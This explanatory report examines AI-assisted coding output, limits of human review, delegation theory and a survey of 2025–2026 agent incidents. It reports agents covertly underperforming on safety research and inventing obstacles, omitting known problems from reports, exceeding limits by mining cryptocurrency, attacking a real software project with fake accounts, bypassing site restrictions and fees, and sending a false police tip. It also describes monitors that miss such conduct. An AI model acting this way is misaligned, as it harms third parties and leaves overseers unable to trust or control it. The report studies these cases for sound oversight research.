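*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. Its records cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share written with AI rose to about 90 per cent.

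Some of this increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. They were also active on about one more day a month than before, rather than using the time they saved to work less.

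Human reviewers could not keep up. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of the total. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. If *τ* had stayed the same and only human review counted as verification, the leak in Catalini and colleagues' formula would also have risen about ninefold.

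There was no sign of such a large rise in errors. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors, the company may have left mainly safe changes unreviewed, or the errors may not have been discovered yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and cannot show whether the code will be harder to maintain.

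The remaining human review also took longer. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to final acceptance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company had unusually generous budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may gain less.

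More pull requests do not necessarily lead to more finished software. In an MIT Sloan article, economist Mert Demirer describes hearing that developers can now do a day's work in minutes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of AI tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

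| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. An elasticity of zero would mean extra code is useless without extra human effort, and higher values mean one can more easily replace the other.

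To see how restrictive 0.25 is, suppose code and human effort start out equally important at one stage. Doubling the code without adding human effort would then raise output by only 21 per cent, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. These limits would loosen if AI agents could also do the work at the later stages.

Checking is only one bottleneck, because someone also has to decide what to build and when it is ready. A single release may now contain more improvements than it used to, while lines of code overstate the gain because agents can write far more of them than a task needs. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps on four large marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

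These studies suggest that delegating programming to AI does save effort, even when people check some of the work. The saving is much smaller than expected from the increase in code. Part of it comes from people checking less, and nobody yet knows what the consequences will be.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

An accountant who spends a 36-hour week briefing agents and checking their work in full can finish 16 tasks like the schools' budgets, compared with nine by hand. Adding more agents would not let her finish more. If each task takes an agent half an hour, a single agent can do all 16 in eight hours.

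She could oversee more agents if each worked alone for longer. If a task took an agent 18 hours and still took her 2.25 hours to brief and check, she could keep eight agents busy. If agents become faster, one person can therefore oversee fewer of them, unless checking becomes faster too.

If she stopped checking, she could brief 144 tasks a week. At a 5 per cent error rate, about seven of them would go wrong, and fixing those would take 432 hours, or 12 weeks of her time.

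*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats the number of agents that an expert can reliably oversee as an important open question. The answer must account for fatigue as well as time, and it will differ between tasks. A principal may accept looser supervision of routine work to save money, while a critical task may justify having one person watch very few agents.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by measuring how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request at 224 organisations that develop AI software in public. The rate stayed at about 80 per cent for pull requests without visible AI involvement and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it.

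Colleagues reviewed less than 30 per cent of the work of people who ran fleets of agents, down from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these agents were in use. The earlier rate was already unusually low, but the fall is still what one would expect if these people produced more than their colleagues could read. Some of them may have checked the work carefully themselves, which this measure would not count.

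### Choosing what to delegate

No one can check everything, so a principal has to decide which decisions she can safely leave to an agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025) bases this choice on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and its *reach*, the options and situations open to it.

The requirements are very strict if she wants to let the agent make any decision at all. Even when the two share the same aims, she must have *total trust* in its beliefs:

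E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

for every possible payoff *X* and every amount *t*. In other words, whenever she learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least $100, she must expect that too. If their aims may differ, she also needs to know that she would agree with its choices. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning what the agent believes and wants, the agent must prefer it as well.

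She needs much less trust to delegate one kind of decision. Suppose she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks rain is as likely as not. A very cautious forecasting program gives a 60 per cent chance of rain when rain is certain and a 40 per cent chance when it is certain to stay dry. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the program buys it only when it will rain, which earns her an average of 25 cents, compared with nothing if she chose for herself. The program would wrongly refuse a 90-cent ticket on a rainy day, but she would have refused it too. Letting the program decide on this bet never leaves her worse off than choosing for herself, even though its estimates are wrong.

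An AI agent with imperfect aims can also outperform a loyal person if it can consider more options. Suppose a loyal purchasing officer knows three local suppliers and saves the council $200 on a $10,000 order. An AI agent searches 500 suppliers and could save $1,200, but it loses $400 of this by giving too much weight to fast delivery. The agent still saves the council $800.

But letting an agent do more can expose the principal to new risks. If the council's agent may also sign long contracts, and one order in 50 leads to a $40,000 mistake, the average loss of $800 per order cancels the whole saving. In that case, the council should let the agent place ordinary orders but not sign long contracts.

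In the model, both principal and agent consistently choose whatever they expect to be best by their own standards. Language models often do not, so even the strict conditions for delegating everything may be too weak for them. The conditions also leave out the effort of checking, which may determine whether delegating is worthwhile in practice.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore recommends considering how easily the principal can verify a result and whether she can reverse it. An agent needs little supervision to draft an email, which can still be changed, but more to send one, which can't be taken back. For high-stakes work, monitoring an AI agent may cost so much that a human is cheaper. If the accountant's agent made errors 10 per cent of the time and a full check took 4 hours, delegating would take her 4.25 hours with the check and an average of 6.25 without it, so she should work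 out the budgets herself.

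## What have AI agents done with the access and resources given them?

The accountant's AI agent could waste her time only by making mistakes. A human purchasing officer might also divert money, shirk or follow her own idea of good policy. In 2025 and 2026, developers and researchers reported AI agents doing things that resemble all three. Most of these reports come from training and tests, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it in ordinary use.

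An agent may take the same action because it has its own goals, because it is too eager to finish its task, or because it has misunderstood the situation. If the town council's agent orders paper from a supplier the council has banned, the council could look for the cause by changing the situation and running the agent again.

| What the council changes | Agent with its own ends | Overeager agent | Mistaken agent |
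|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an easy, permitted way to finish the task | Still uses the banned supplier | Stops | May continue |
| Tells the agent that the supplier is banned | Still uses the banned supplier | May continue | Stops |

These predictions are rough, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

### Mining cryptocurrency on the developers' computers

The case that looks most like diversion involves computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The team gave ROME servers with powerful chips to practise on. A firewall later flagged suspicious traffic from those servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

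The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several training runs and coincided with moments when the agent was running code. The team found in the agent's logs that it had started the activity itself, using some of the chips for mining and opening an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither was part of a task or needed to complete one. This harmed the developers, who had less computing power for training and higher costs. They did not report how often the agent did this.

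The team calls the agent's behavior a side effect of training an agent to use tools. The agent may have been seeking resources or repeating something it had learned from public code. It probably wasn't being overzealous about its task, since mining did not help with it. It would help to know who controlled the account that received the coins and whether the agent ever tried to spend them, but the team reports neither.

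### Dearer flights for richer users

A personal AI agent may spend its user's money, and it can often read emails that reveal how much money the user has. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to such information affects what the agent recommends. They invented 32 users who differed in their finances, employment, health, neighbourhood and recent life events, and tested agents based on 13 language models. Each agent searched a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes and recommended five. Some agents knew nothing about the user, while others could look up a profile or read the user's emails. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials.

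Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of purchase with reliable data. The table shows the average price difference when the agent could look up the user's whole profile.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
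| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable flight, so these gaps alone do not show that the agents served anyone badly. The gap is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, although the list included a flight for $91. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, the gap was only about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

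Priyanshu and colleagues found that setting a price limit worked better than asking for the cheapest option. It nearly eliminated the gap in most of the more capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's financial information also removed most of the gap. Hiding only the user's employment did not, and it increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance from $122 to $171 a month. The study did not test a direct instruction to ignore the user's wealth.

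The extra spending differs from the purchasing officer's order from her brother's firm because no seller was paying these agents. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the agents interpret "cheapest" in light of what they think the user can comfortably afford, which would make the extra spending an error about what the user wants. The effect of a price limit supports this explanation, because a number leaves less to interpret. The users were fictional, so no one was harmed, but a real user might never learn that a cheaper flight existed.

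### Poor work and missing warnings

OpenAI's researchers encountered something closer to shirking when they assigned AI safety research tasks to the model GPT-6 Astra. According to their account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the problem.

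OpenAI then gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks with different descriptions. The model met about 16 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task appeared to be about making AI more capable, and about 10 per cent when it appeared to be about safety. Telling the model to be careful widened this gap by half. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

Unlike a lazy clerk, a model that adds unnecessary steps saves itself no effort. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says there is no evidence that the poor work was strategic. He suggests that the model may treat safety tasks as suspicious, perhaps because they often involve studying bad behaviour, but avoid refusing them openly. If so, the conduct is closer to policy drift than to shirking. OpenAI could test this by explaining to the model why a task is legitimate and seeing whether its work improves.

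An agent can also do the work but report on it incompletely. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and reports that extra instructions in the company's programming tool made these omissions much less common.

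If the accountant's agent didn't tell her that a file was missing, she might approve a budget that omitted a whole school. The agent may have hidden the problem to make its work look better, or may have thought it unimportant. Asking the agent directly whether anything was missing would help distinguish the two, since an agent that meant to hide the problem would probably deny it.

Training an agent to persist with difficult tasks may also make it exceed its authority. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes this trade-off. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after it sometimes acted without permission in tests and misreported what it had done. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this problem if developers reward finished tasks but cannot easily measure whether the agent should have stopped to ask.

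### An attack on a stranger's software

One of the most serious cases of an agent exceeding its task happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To measure everything the models could do, it gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

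According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model overstepped in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that two of the fake accounts argued with him until he began to doubt his judgement. He then tested the code safely and confirmed it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting damage, though the attack must have taken up Demir's and the maintainer's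 time.

AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task seem impossible to complete by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain their conduct.

The attack might also have been an honest mistake, because the agent had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the attack in a simulation. The researchers edited the agent's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even after 16 edits, it attacked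 in every replay. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

A simple mistake of fact therefore cannot explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports *motivated reasoning*, in which the model accepts bad arguments for a conclusion that lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 took signs that the maintainer used AI programming tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent. The researchers found many invalid arguments that the maintainer was simulated and none that the maintainer was real, whereas random mistakes would have gone in both directions.

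Excess zeal fits this evidence best, because the attack served the task and the agent usually obeyed a clear ban. Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where the models themselves said that doing so would cause harm. But the tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

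### Forms, fees and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies. It considered these cases much less serious. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning the agent worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

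In one test, a model ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool and exploited a weakness in the university's server to finish its calculations. On two other occasions, Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the usual fee. These cases look like overeagerness, because the agent used the access only for its task. Anthropic could check this by offering the agent a permitted source for the same data.

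Other cases look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them, according to the Russian news site The Insider.

While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same small model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

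Anthropic thinks the model was writing sample content and did not intend to deceive anyone, although a person who sent the same tip would be lying. Researchers could test this interpretation by telling the model that detectives read the form and checking whether it still sends the tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did not mislead an investigation. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

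### How common is this in ordinary use?

Few of these cases come from ordinary use, but on one of the two occasions when Mythos 5 avoided a fee, it was helping an Anthropic researcher with normal work. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mentions media reports of another case, in which someone in Australia asked an AI agent to reserve a place in an early gym class, and the agent broke into the gym's booking system and removed another person's reservation.

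The user got the place, and a stranger bore the loss. The attack on the software project would likewise have harmed its maintainer and users, not AISI. Agency cost includes only losses to the principal and agent, so it excludes harm to third parties.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million of its own records, mostly from tests and training, and found nothing else as serious. But only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for closer review, so most of the agents probably had no opportunity to cause such an incident. A rate of four in 481 million would therefore greatly understate the risk from an agent with internet access.

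*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, reports that the company's monitoring found an earlier model, Mythos Preview, circumventing restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. At just under that rate, a firm whose agents produced a million responses a day could have nearly 100 cases daily. Monitoring may also miss cases. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

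Tests do not provide a reliable rate either, because a model's score in one test is a poor guide to how it will behave with different instructions. OpenAI based one test on an incident in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports the opposite order in AISI's simulations, where Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. Astra's rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits.

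The clearest evidence of agents pursuing their own goals comes from simulations. Anthropic has described simulated cases in which a model disobeyed a user to protect another model or influence an evaluation. No real incident described here clearly shows an agent pursuing its own goals. The ROME mining comes closest, because it used up resources without helping with the task.

### People who cheat through a machine

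A principal may also use an agent to do something she would hesitate to do herself. In one experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), by Nils Köbis and co-authors, participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. When people reported their own rolls, about 95 per cent were honest. When they could delegate the reporting to a machine and give it only a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five chose complete honesty. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine were more honest than those who gave it only a general goal.

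Köbis and co-authors also found that language models were much more likely than human agents to obey an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Specific prohibitions made the models less likely to obey, but usually did not stop them completely.

The agent in these experiments does what the principal wants and the harm falls on someone else, so the agent is not diverting anything. Making agents more loyal would not help. The results also make motive harder to judge in real incidents. A firm that tells its agent only to get the lowest price can benefit if the agent breaks a rule, and can later blame the agent for being overzealous. To judge whether the firm wanted the rule broken, an investigator would need to see what limits the firm set and what it did after earlier violations.
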